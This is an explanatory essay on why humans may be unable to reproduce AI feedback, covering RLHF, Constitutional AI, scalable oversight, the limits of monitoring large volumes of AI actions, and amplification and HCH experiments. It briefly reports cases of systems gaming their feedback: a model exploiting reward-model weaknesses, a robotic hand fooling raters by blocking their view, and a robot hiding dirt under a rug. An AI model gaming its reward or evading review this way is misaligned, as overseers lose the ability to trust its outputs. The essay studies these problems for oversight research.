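# Impractical versus impossible: two senses in which humans cannot reproduce AI feedback

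## AI feedback and the two reasons people cannot reproduce it

AI feedback is a score, preference, critique or verdict that an AI system gives on an output and that developers use to train or check an AI system. It began as a cheap substitute for the judgments of paid human raters, and in many cases a person could still look at the same output and reach the same verdict. But AI systems now also judge work that no person has judged, which can happen for two different reasons. Judging the work may take experts months, or the verdict may depend on something that people do not know and would not discover by thinking for longer. People may say that humans "cannot" give the feedback in either case, but it is impractical in the first and impossible in the second. The difference matters because the best-known proposals for keeping AI feedback faithful to human wishes work by replacing time that humans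 would otherwise spend judging. It is much less clear whether they can also make up for knowledge that humans lack.

### How feedback trains a model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully. Developers usually add that tendency with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a "reward model" to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model.

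Raters express these preferences by comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical example. Two models were asked who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second, longer answer.

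Thousands of such choices train the reward model, which gives any answer a single number, r. The usual assumption is that a person's chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, a person is equally likely to choose either. If A leads by one point, a person should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

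In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues explain that the language model may drift towards answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. To limit this drift, developers subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the distance between the model and its starting version (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ).

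The penalty limits the damage but does not remove its cause. The reward model learns what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of the wrong thing. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which raters trained a robotic hand to grasp an object while watching flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of towards the object, and the raters could not tell the difference from the images.

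### When an AI gives the verdicts

Replacing the human rater with an AI changes less of this process than one might expect. In *Constitutional AI*, the paper from the AI company Anthropic that introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out that the reward in RLHF already comes from an AI model rather than directly from a person, though that model has usually learned from tens of thousands of human labels. They replaced the human labels for harmfulness with about ten written principles but kept human labels for helpfulness. A model criticized and revised its own harmful answers using these principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then produced pairs of answers, an AI chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle, and the researchers used these choices in training the reward model.

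Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned from human labels for harm. The test also showed that ordinary people could judge the finished assistant's answers, and they could also have judged any pair of answers that the AI compared during training.

A large part of AI feedback's appeal is its low price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Human raters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but an AI judge tends to repeat the same mistake, which the model then learns in training. An AI judge's consistency is therefore weak evidence that its labels are correct.

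An AI's greater accuracy also does not show that people cannot reach its verdicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI rater and 475 paid participants check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the participants 75.1% on average. The answer key came from other human raters, whom the researchers trusted to do high-quality work, so people could reach the right verdicts on these sentences even though the typical participant, who completed about 25 ratings an hour, often did not.

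### Cost and knowledge

To "reproduce" an AI's verdict here means to reach the same verdict by one's own judgment and understand why it is right. Copying the AI's calculation does not count, because a clerk could in principle work through a model's arithmetic by hand and arrive at the same score without understanding the output any better. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) take a similar view of computer code in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, arguing that approval without comprehension is meaningless. They propose that engineers explain AI-written work to an independent auditor without an AI's help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

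Some AI feedback is cost-limited, meaning that people could reproduce it if they had enough time and money. In the standard illustration, from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), an AI drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers could verify that the text achieves what the clients wanted, but this would take so long that labelling even one such contract would be prohibitively expensive. The proposed remedy is to train another AI to find flaws. If the clients wanted the right to leave the deal after two years, and a definition deep in an appendix cancels that right, the second AI points to the few lines that matter. A lawyer can then quickly decide whether they defeat the clients' purpose. The lawyer already had the expertise to make that decision and only needed help finding the lines.

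Suppose instead that an AI has learned from millions of contracts and their outcomes, and it marks a four-line clause as dangerous. A lawyer studies the clause for a month and finds nothing wrong. The AI's verdict rests on an intuition that no lawyer has and that the AI cannot put into words. This case is invented, but Shah and colleagues write that an AI's reasons may come from statistical correlations in a large dataset, or from concepts that it can learn from experience and that have no short description in ordinary language. Such feedback is knowledge-limited, meaning that it depends on knowledge that people lack and could not gain by deliberating longer.

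A developer wants either verdict to be anchored to human intent. An AI judgment is anchored when it tracks what the people concerned want closely enough that someone could identify a departure and correct it. This is different from accuracy. The AI might predict perfectly that the four-line clause will end in a lawsuit, while the clients, who know their business, would accept the lawsuit to get a better price. Someone has to know what the AI was weighing to notice that it judged the clause against the wrong goal.

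With the long contract, the lawyer can read the disputed lines and see whether the flaw-finding AI has raised a false alarm. With the four-line clause, a disagreement between the lawyer and the AI is hard to interpret. The AI may have erred, it may be judging by a standard the clients would reject, or the lawyer may be missing a real problem. The lawyer's agreement would be no more informative. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the same point about research tasks with no clear test of success, arguing that people's approval does not indicate that the work is correct when they cannot supervise it well.

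### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the study of methods for judging AI outputs reliably when unaided people either cannot do so or would need too much time or money. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considers only the second case. In its example, the developers of an office-cleaning robot would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after examining the room for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training run. They instead use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that learns from that signal may do well by sweeping the mess under the rug. The user could find the mess by lifting the rug, but doing so every time would be impractical.

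Six years later Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. They wanted techniques that keep working when models have important knowledge that people lack, in which case giving people more time to evaluate may not help. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties under one heading: the high cost of frequent human evaluation, and behaviour too complex for people to evaluate easily. Researchers at DeepMind now prefer the term "amplified oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues note, "scalable" can also suggest merely covering very many inputs.

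The amount of human work required is the more pressing of the two difficulties at present, at least in software. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. If they are right, a reviewer could follow almost any given piece of this code but not all of it, as with the long contract but on a much larger scale. The problem with the four-line clause could also arise soon, since an AI need not surpass experts in general to pick up one pattern that they have missed.

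### DeepMind's target

Shah and colleagues set a standard for oversight that covers both difficulties. By this standard, feedback on an AI's output should be as good as that of a person who understood all the reasons the AI produced that output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision.

Unlimited reflection removes the limits of time and effort. A lawyer with this ability could read all of the several thousand pages and check every definition against every clause that uses it, without tiring. The ability must also include freedom from lapses in attention and care, because unlimited time alone doesn't prevent mistakes. Casper and colleagues report a study in which people had unlimited time to look for errors in summaries written by a model and still missed over half of the critical errors.

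Reflection doesn't help with the four-line clause, though, because the lawyer has nothing new to reflect on. The target therefore also includes an understanding of all the AI's reasons, which removes the knowledge limit. The lawyer would then know whatever the AI had learned from its millions of cases, and could ask whether it bears on what these particular clients want. Understanding alone would not be enough for the long contract, because a lawyer who understood the reason for every clause would still have thousands of pages of reasons to weigh.

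Shah and colleagues use "all of the reasons" to cover any factor behind the output that is present in the AI or its training process, including factors that the AI cannot state. A factor counts if researchers could detect it by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They compare such factors to a person's unconscious biases. The wordless intuition about the clause therefore counts as a reason, but facts that are absent from the AI altogether do not. For example, an AI that jokes about death to a user who, unknown to the AI, is at a funeral has made a mistake, but fully understanding its reasons would not have exposed the problem.

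No one meets this description, and no one is expected to. The target defines good feedback but doesn't specify how to get it. It also differs greatly from ordinary RLHF, which, according to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), trains a model on the supervisor's immediate and superficial wishes instead of on what she would want if she knew more and had thought more. Proposed methods for approximating the target include debate, in which two AIs argue before a weaker judge, as well as amplification and HCH, which replace one person's long reflection with the work of many assistants or imagined copies.

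In ordinary RLHF, the link between feedback and human intent starts with a person comparing two answers and choosing one. For the long contract, the link is the claim that a lawyer would agree with the AI's verdict if given the time. A doubtful client can test that claim by paying a lawyer to review a sample of clauses. For the four-line clause, the claim is that a lawyer would agree if they understood something no lawyer understands, so no client can pay to have it tested. The central question throughout the subject is what ties an AI's verdict to human intent when no person has given that verdict.

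## Where expensive ends and impossible begins

The division of AI feedback into the impractical and the impossible faces a simple objection. A neural network reaches its verdict through a long series of multiplications and additions. A person with enough paper could carry these out, starting from the numbers that encode a contract and ending with the number that marks a clause as dangerous. If so, people could reach any AI verdict "given enough time", and calling it "impossible" would only exaggerate how impractical it is.

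### Doing the arithmetic by hand

The idea of a person standing in for a computer is almost as old as the electronic computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine" for chess, written instructions that someone could follow without knowing the rules of chess or even that the symbols stood for moves. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small sums and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In the best-known version, from the philosopher John Searle in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters.

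Searle argued that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. Philosophers still dispute this, but the point about oversight doesn't depend on who is right. Even if the stadium as a whole understood Portuguese, none of the students could have said whether the translation was any good, and someone overseeing an AI needs to be able to judge its output.

Suppose a developer accidentally trained the contract-reading AI on reversed labels, so that it marks safe clauses as dangerous. A clerk who worked through its arithmetic correctly would reach the same wrong verdict. By calculating by hand, the clerk can find a sum that a faulty chip got wrong, but can't discover that the network learned the wrong thing, because the clerk uses the same learned numbers. To judge the verdict, the clerk would need some understanding of contracts.

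### How many steps a person would need

A better version of the objection replaces the AI's steps with steps that a person can judge. It relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held hypothesis that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) can imitate any realistic computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. This means that if the computer takes t steps, the Turing machine takes at most about t^k steps, where k is a fixed number. Quantum computers may be an exception.

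Human judgment is presumably a computation, as is the AI's. A person should then need at most polynomially more steps than the AI to do the same computation. If this is right, people can in principle reproduce any AI judgment, and the only difference is the number of steps.

That number can still be impractically large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* cites a proof that a Turing machine can imitate a standard model of an ordinary computer with "cubic" overhead, meaning t steps become roughly t³. If the same exponent applied between an AI and a person, a verdict that took the AI 10,000 steps would take the person 10^12 steps. At one step a second, without sleep, that is about 31,700 years. Many people could finish sooner if they could divide up the steps, but one verdict would still take about 278 million hours of work, which would cost about $14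 billion at $50 an hour.

A rich government could just about pay that. But if the exponent were five instead of three, the same verdict would take 10^20 steps. At one step a second, that is about 3.2 trillion years, over 200 times the age of the universe. The thesis sets no upper limit on the exponent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even n^1000 counts as polynomial by the usual definition.

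Differences in cost can become so large that it is reasonable to treat them as differences in kind. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) contrasts reading one 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. It also uses prime numbers to illustrate what it means to know something. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that one" also picks out exactly one number, and a program could find it in a finite number of steps, but nobody would call it a known prime. The paper explains that we have an efficient way to write out the digits of the first number, but no comparably efficient method that is guaranteed to find those of the second. By the same standard, people are not in a position to give a verdict that would take them trillions of years to reach.

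Such a verdict can still be called impractical rather than impossible for humans to reproduce, as long as a person could check every step of the long human version. Debate protocols try to use this by having a person check only a few of the steps.

But the Church–Turing argument doesn't establish that such a version always exists. It shows that a person could carry out the steps, each of which might be as simple as multiplying two numbers. Working out why the arithmetic gives good answers is a different task and may take much longer. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a forum post, asks whether people reasoning in explicit steps could match an AI that proved theorems as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did, by sudden insights that he could not explain. One reply suggests that people might first have to develop a new theory of reasoning under mathematical uncertainty, and that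 the effort of working out how a program succeeds could grow faster than any polynomial. Nobody has measured this, but if the reply is right, "given enough time" includes the time needed to make a scientific discovery, and nobody can predict how long that would take.

The argument also assumes that the person starts with the same information as the AI. The thesis is about what a machine can compute from a given input. A lawyer who has not seen the millions of contracts behind the AI's verdict on a four-line clause has only the clause and what they already know. Working from these for longer will not recover what the other contracts contained.

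### Oversight as a matter of quantity

These theoretical limits may matter less than they seem to, because people could understand much of the work that needs overseeing if they had enough time. For instance, a reviewer who spent long enough reading a coding agent's changes, its tests and the record of its actions would probably discover whether it had added a security hole. There is a good case that AIs taking a huge number of such ordinary actions is a more central problem than the one discussions of scalable oversight often imagine, in which a very powerful AI's actions have subtle properties that no person could understand.

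One argument for this view is that a company overseeing many actions will spend only a tiny part of its budget on each, and this share determines how subtle a problem its reviewers can catch. Another is that much of the risk may come from early systems that are not far beyond human ability. A dangerous action by such a system could easily escape a five-minute review, but it would be unlikely to escape notice if the company spent its entire budget examining that one action.

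Suppose a company has $50 million to oversee 10 million actions. That is $5 per action, which buys six minutes from a reviewer who earns $50 an hour. If a thorough expert review costs $20,000, the company can afford only 2,500 of them, or one for every 4,000 actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, there are 1,000 harmful actions, and a random sample of 2,500 has about a 22% chance of including at least one. The company would probably miss all of the harmful actions, even though it could understand any action it chose to examine.

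An AI could improve these odds by screening every action first. At $1 per action, screening would cost $10 million and leave enough for 2,000 expert reviews of the most suspicious actions. If the screening were very good, the experts might see all 1,000 harmful actions, but the company would be relying on the AI to judge which actions look suspicious. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the argument that one system is safe depends on the safety of the assistant that helped check it, and nobody has yet shown how to build the first safe assistant. The post also rejects the idea that developers could always pay more people to give feedback. It predicts that all the available human labour would be too little to align AI robustly even on simple tasks, unless models learn more from each example, though it doesn't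 estimate how much labour would be needed.

If models learned more from each example, the same budget could pay for more expert work on each label. For a model that needed only 10,000 training labels instead of 10 million, the same $50 million would pay for $5,000 of expert work per label. This would not help with monitoring a system already in use, where a harmful action matters whether or not anyone learns from it. Spending more also can't always make review faster. If an agent has to wait three weeks for an expert to approve its next action, the review may be too slow to use even when it is affordable.

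The quantitative view also assumes that people can judge actions one at a time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a case in which they can't. An AI writes ten research papers, each giving evidence that its successor is safe, and all ten may depend on one assumption about how AI systems behave. If each paper had a 20% chance of being misleading and their errors were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. If every error came from the shared assumption, the chance would still be 20%. A company could pay for a careful review of each paper and still badly overestimate the strength of the evidence, because the problem is in how the papers relate to each other.

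Defenders of the quantitative view also accept that some actions could be so subtle that examining even one would cost more than the company's whole budget. For those actions, it makes no practical difference whether people can't afford to understand them or could never understand them. The distinction matters for less subtle actions, where defenders expect most of the risk from early systems to be. Yet Bodkin and colleagues know of no literature on how to extend human oversight itself to very large volumes of AI output.

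### What money can buy

Casper and colleagues drew an early version of this distinction in their survey of RLHF. They call a problem "tractable" if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and "fundamental" if solving it would require something else. Mistakes due to haste or inattention are tractable. So is the problem of the robotic hand that fooled its raters, who only needed a better view. One fundamental problem is that people can give poor feedback on difficult tasks even with perfect information and extended time.

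The distinction Casper and colleagues draw between tractable and fundamental problems, which they describe as soft, doesn't quite match the difference between expensive and impossible. Their survey classes as fundamental some cases in which evaluators could find the information they need through extensive research, but the research isn't feasible in practice. It also calls the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback fundamental, because budgets are always finite. A contract of several thousand pages would therefore pose a fundamental problem for RLHF, even though lawyers could judge it if someone paid them.

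The robotic hand example suggests a more useful test, which is whether people could buy something that would give them the knowledge they lack. The raters couldn't have gained that knowledge by looking at the same pictures for longer, but a second camera would have supplied it. Whether anything people could buy would help depends on what kind of knowledge is missing.

Unobserved facts are usually the easiest to obtain by spending money. A developer can install a camera, keep better records or send someone to look. The exceptions are facts that left no trace, such as what a client said in a phone call that nobody recorded or remembers.

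Other facts require an experiment. Doctors can't work out whether a new drug is safe just by thinking about it, but a company can pay for a trial. The verdict on the drug fits both definitions, because more deliberation would not produce it but enough time and money would. For practical purposes it belongs with the expensive verdicts, since everyone knows which experiment to run. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a historical example. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. But some experiments are too dangerous to run. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the opportunity to cause a disaster to see whether it would, so researchers have to study safer substitutes and judge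 how much the results reveal about the real case.

When a rater lacks a skill that takes years to learn, it may be easy to hire someone who has it. A person without medical training can't learn to read an X-ray in an afternoon, but can reach a radiologist by phone in minutes. Hiring gets harder when no single expert has all the necessary skills. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses this case with "complementary labels", which state what the answer is not. For example, a heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease.

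These partial judgments are enough to measure an AI's accuracy. Imagine that every question has five possible answers and that, for each question, an expert rules out one of the four wrong answers, chosen at random. When the AI is right, its answer never matches the one ruled out. When it is wrong, it matches a quarter of the time. If m is the share of questions on which they match, then:

accuracy = 1 − 4m

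If the AI's answer matches the ruled-out answer on 5% of questions, its accuracy is about 80%, even though no expert gave the correct answer to any question. The paper proves that an estimate from such labels is right on average, and shows how to combine many such labels with a few ordinary ones. This works because the knowledge already exists, spread across different people.

An intuition learned from a large amount of data is much harder for humans to reproduce. Suppose a lawyer tried to acquire the AI's intuition about the four-line clause by reading the same contracts. At ten minutes each, one million contracts would take about 83 years of full-time work. A hundred lawyers could read 10,000 each in under a year, but none of them would have seen the whole pattern. They could pool their notes and count how often a certain phrase led to a lawsuit, but only if they already knew which phrase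 to count. The obstacle is at first the amount of work, but it becomes a lack of knowledge, because no one can notice the pattern until one mind holds all of it.

People may also lack the concepts that a verdict depends on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expects that as AIs take over more safety research, their assessments will increasingly use concepts and structures unfamiliar to humans. People can learn new concepts. No physicist in 1900 had special relativity, and undergraduates now learn it in a few weeks. But someone first had to invent it and then find a good way to teach it, and funding such an attempt doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

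The AI's reasons are a separate kind of missing knowledge because they are facts about the AI, not about the thing it judges. A lawyer could know everything about a clause and still not know whether the AI marked it dangerous because it was dangerous or because similar warnings had earned high scores in training. Developers can ask the AI, but its reasons may be "inaccessible information", which they can't reliably train it to report. They can also pay researchers to study its internal activity, but this may not reveal the reasons.

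Finally, some questions have no unique answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* contrasts "crisp" tasks, which have clear success criteria, with "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though they would struggle to define what makes it a bus. It is harder to judge how much one experiment reveals about the safety of a different AI. Existing scalable oversight methods assume that a single person can judge each small part of a problem clearly and correctly. When experts disagree, asking ten more gives a better measure of the disagreement but doesn't settle it. If they disagree because they want different things, there may be no fact that would resolve it, and someone has to decide whose judgment counts.

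### Producing a verdict and recognizing one

People can judge a verdict without producing it themselves. The lawyer with the long contract might never have found the definition that cancelled the clients' right to leave, but reproduced the AI's verdict by understanding the problem once the AI pointed it out. A code reviewer can likewise judge how good a program is without knowing how to write a better one.

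Finding an answer can be far harder than recognizing that it is correct. Ramanujan once heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find that house's number and n. Most people would struggle to find the answer, which is house 204 on a street of 288, but they could check in a minute that the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. Ramanujan immediately gave a formula that solved all puzzles of this kind, and explained only that the answer had come to mind.

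Ramanujan left nearly 3,900 results, and other mathematicians have since proved almost all of them correct. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* points out that no mathematician since has reasoned in the same style. Later mathematicians could not have produced the results as Ramanujan did, but they could confirm that they were true, because a mathematical claim can be checked regardless of where it came from.

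Computer scientists study the same gap in the P versus NP problem. P is, roughly, the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check efficiently. No one knows whether the two classes are the same. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* suggests that if they were, it would be as if everyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. The paper also mentions a case in which someone can produce an answer without recognizing it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a person calculate with encrypted data and get a result they can't read, while someone with the key can read it and may be able to tell that it is correct. The clerk who works through a neural network by hand is in the same position as the person without the key.

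People can more easily recognize an AI's feedback as correct when it points to something specific. "This definition on page 2,140 cancels the right to leave" directs the lawyer to a few lines, while checking "This contract has no serious flaws" could mean reading all of the several thousand pages. So people may be able to check an AI reviewer's objections easily but its approvals hardly at all. A developer who only checks the objections will catch false alarms but not missed flaws.

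Even an objection to the four-line clause is hard to check, although it shows the lawyer exactly where to look. If the AI could find a different kind of evidence, such as three earlier lawsuits over almost the same wording, the lawyer might understand the danger in an afternoon without acquiring the AI's intuition.

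## How amplification and HCH stand in for unlimited human time

DeepMind's target for oversight includes a person with unlimited time to reflect. No such person exists, but many people with an hour each might do the same work, and a model that had learned to imitate them might do it with little further human effort. Paul Christiano set out this idea in a series of essays from 2016 and later developed it at OpenAI. It consists of a training method, iterated amplification, and an imagined process called HCH that the training is meant to approximate. If it works as Christiano hoped, an AI's verdict on a contract of several thousand pages could count as a human verdict even though no human had read the whole contract.

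### Splitting a question

In Christiano's example, an assistant doesn't know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person who has twenty seconds to answer that question asks the assistant how people measure solubility, and it replies that they measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre, gets the answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms, and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

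Together, the person and the assistant answered a question that the assistant could not answer alone. Christiano calls this amplification. The person chose the smaller questions and compared the replies, but both quantities came from the assistant. If neither of them had known how much salt dissolves in water, splitting the question would not have given them the number. Christiano recognized this obstacle from the start.

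Many useful questions also require someone to decide what matters. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Finding out how well a design works could take ten years, which is too slow for training a model. But a person could ask several copies of an assistant which routes each design serves well, what it would cost and what might go wrong. The question of cost could be split further into construction, maintenance and disruption. If one design is cheaper and the other serves more people, the person has to weigh these against each other, and in doing so shows the model what a good answer is.

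### Training a model on the amplified answers

Going through all these steps for every question would be slow, so Christiano and colleagues train a model to give the final answer directly. They write H for the human, X for the model and Amplify^H(X) for the human working with several copies of X. H receives a question, asks X a series of smaller questions, and uses the replies to write an answer. The researchers then train X to predict H's final answer from the original question alone, a step known as distillation. This makes X a better assistant, so H can answer slightly harder questions in the next round, and X then learns from those answers.

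At first X answers at random, so H can only answer questions that need no help. X learns to copy these answers, and H can then answer questions one step harder with X's help, and so on. To save human effort, the researchers also train a second model, H', to imitate how H splits questions and combines X's answers. This should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task, and H' can then produce most of the training data.

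Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved through a similar cycle. It used a neural network's predictions to search through many possible continuations of a game, then trained the network to predict the result of the search. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so the program had an outside measure of success. Iterated amplification has no such measure, and the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how H chooses questions and combines the replies.

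Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five problems with known answers. In one, the model was shown a rule for rearranging 64 items and had to say where a particular item would be after dozens of applications. One can find its position after 50 applications by finding its position after 25, then asking where an item starting there would be after 25 more. A short program split the questions in place of H. Training used this program 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The models learned all five problems almost as quickly as they did from correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question.

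This was good evidence that a model can improve steadily by learning from a process that depends on the model itself. The researchers acknowledged that it gave no evidence that people can split up real questions, because a program did the splitting.

The trained model also doesn't have to follow the steps that produced its training data. It may find a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole, which is faster but leaves no record of smaller questions for anyone to inspect. To check the model's answer, a person would have to work through the question again with the model's help and compare the results.

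### Humans consulting HCH

HCH takes the same idea to its limit. In this thought experiment, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this process "Humans Consulting HCH" and in 2016 considered it the best available way to define a person's enlightened judgment precisely.

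A version that people could actually carry out would have to stop somewhere. If each person works for one hour and asks ten smaller questions, and there are six levels of people below the one at the top, the total number of hours is:

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111

Answering one question would take about 556 working years of 2,000 hours each and, at $50 an hour, cost about $56 million. Nine-tenths of the people would be at the bottom level, answering without help. Adding one more level would make it ten times as expensive.

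Distillation could avoid most of this human work. A first model learns to imitate one person working alone for an hour. A person who asks that model ten questions then does the equivalent of 11 hours of work, and a second model learns to imitate the result. After six models, a person who spends one hour and asks the latest model ten questions does the equivalent of all 1,111,111 hours. If each model needed 10,000 human answers to learn from, the training would take 60,000 hours of human work, or 30 working years, but developers would only have to do it once. Nobody knows how many answers a realistic task would need.

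Christiano also defined versions of HCH that use real algorithms. In HCH^P, an algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting HCH^P. P only has to predict one person's answer at a time, which is easier than predicting the result of the infinite process, though the answers will generally be worse. In max-HCH^A, a reinforcement learning algorithm A searches for the answer that a person would rate most highly after consulting max-HCH^A. Christiano guessed that max-HCH^A could probably be as capable as A, but that HCH^P probably could not be as capable as P.

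HCH^P and Max-HCH^A are tied to human intent in different ways. HCH^P gives an answer that a person would plausibly have written, while Max-HCH^A may give one that no person would have thought of. This makes Max-HCH^A more powerful but also lets it exploit weaknesses in the person's judgment, as a language model can exploit a reward model in RLHF.

Over a million people with an hour each might not be able to do the work of one person with 556 years. That one person could spend the first decade learning a subject, but everyone in HCH has to start afresh. Christiano once guessed that ten levels of people, each given a day and allowed to ask ten questions, would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity. That is about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, and Christiano added that most people were less optimistic.

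### Why the result might count as a human verdict

The argument for trusting such a process resembles a proof by induction. The questions at the bottom are simple enough for a person to judge well in an hour. If people judge well whenever the answers they receive are good, then people at every higher level will also judge well. If each distilled model also gives the same answers as the process it imitates, the last model's answer will be close to one that people could have reached with enough time.

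People could then check an AI's verdict on the long contract one part at a time. A lawyer who doubts that the clients have lost their right to leave could read the clause that grants that right and the definition that cancels it, or ask the AI to split either part further.

The argument assumes that people can split hard questions into parts they can judge, that mistakes in the parts don't build up, and that the models imitate people faithfully. It would also fail if people judged badly even when given good answers.

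### Splitting real questions

Ought, a research non-profit, set out to test the first of these assumptions. Its *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question, with 100 fast copies of themselves to help. Each copy also has 15 minutes and might have 100 copies of its own. "Factored cognition" means dividing reasoning this way into many small tasks that people can do without knowing the overall problem.

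From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed on their notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. One person alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 puzzles and solving four. This is only weak evidence that the puzzles were hard to split, because the volunteers had little practice and only 25 of the puzzles had more than five people working on them. One participant recalled sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading what others had already tried.

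Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step and never the whole review. The procedure accepted a claim only if the combined ratings for every step were high enough.

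With two layers of argument, the judges' combined ratings were right about 69% of the time, with 10 of 24 true claims accepted and only 1 of 25 false ones. When judges saw only the claim, accuracy was 55%. But the judges disagreed so much that the results depended on how the researchers combined the ratings, and the researchers chose that method after seeing the data. With other settings, accuracy on the two-layer arguments also fell to 55%.

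Some of the mistakes show why splitting is difficult. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations included the words "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the activists were immature adults, but the evidence was spread across it and the second expert could quote only about 200 characters at a time. The long contract could cause the same problem. Someone reading only the appendix may see nothing wrong with a definition that cancels a right granted two thousand pages earlier. Someone higher up has to think to ask whether any definition affects that right.

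Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) split a task in a fixed way, so that nobody had to choose the smaller questions. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained the language model GPT-3 to summarize short passages of novels, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Human raters compared summaries at each level without reading the book. Having them read it would have cost over 50 times as much for each piece of training data.

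About 5% of the books received a summary as good as a human-written one, but many summaries left out important details or missed the broader context. A theme that develops over thirty chapters has no obvious place to split. The method did give people a practical way to check the model, since they could often trace a doubtful fact through the summaries to the original passage. Wu and colleagues still called it an open question how far natural tasks can be split.

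### When AIs do the splitting

Researchers have since largely replaced the people in these experiments with language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a developer designs the steps for answering questions about scientific papers, compares the results with correct answers, and splits whichever step is failing into smaller ones. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that having humans split up the work is hard to extend to complex tasks, and proposes training models to split it instead.

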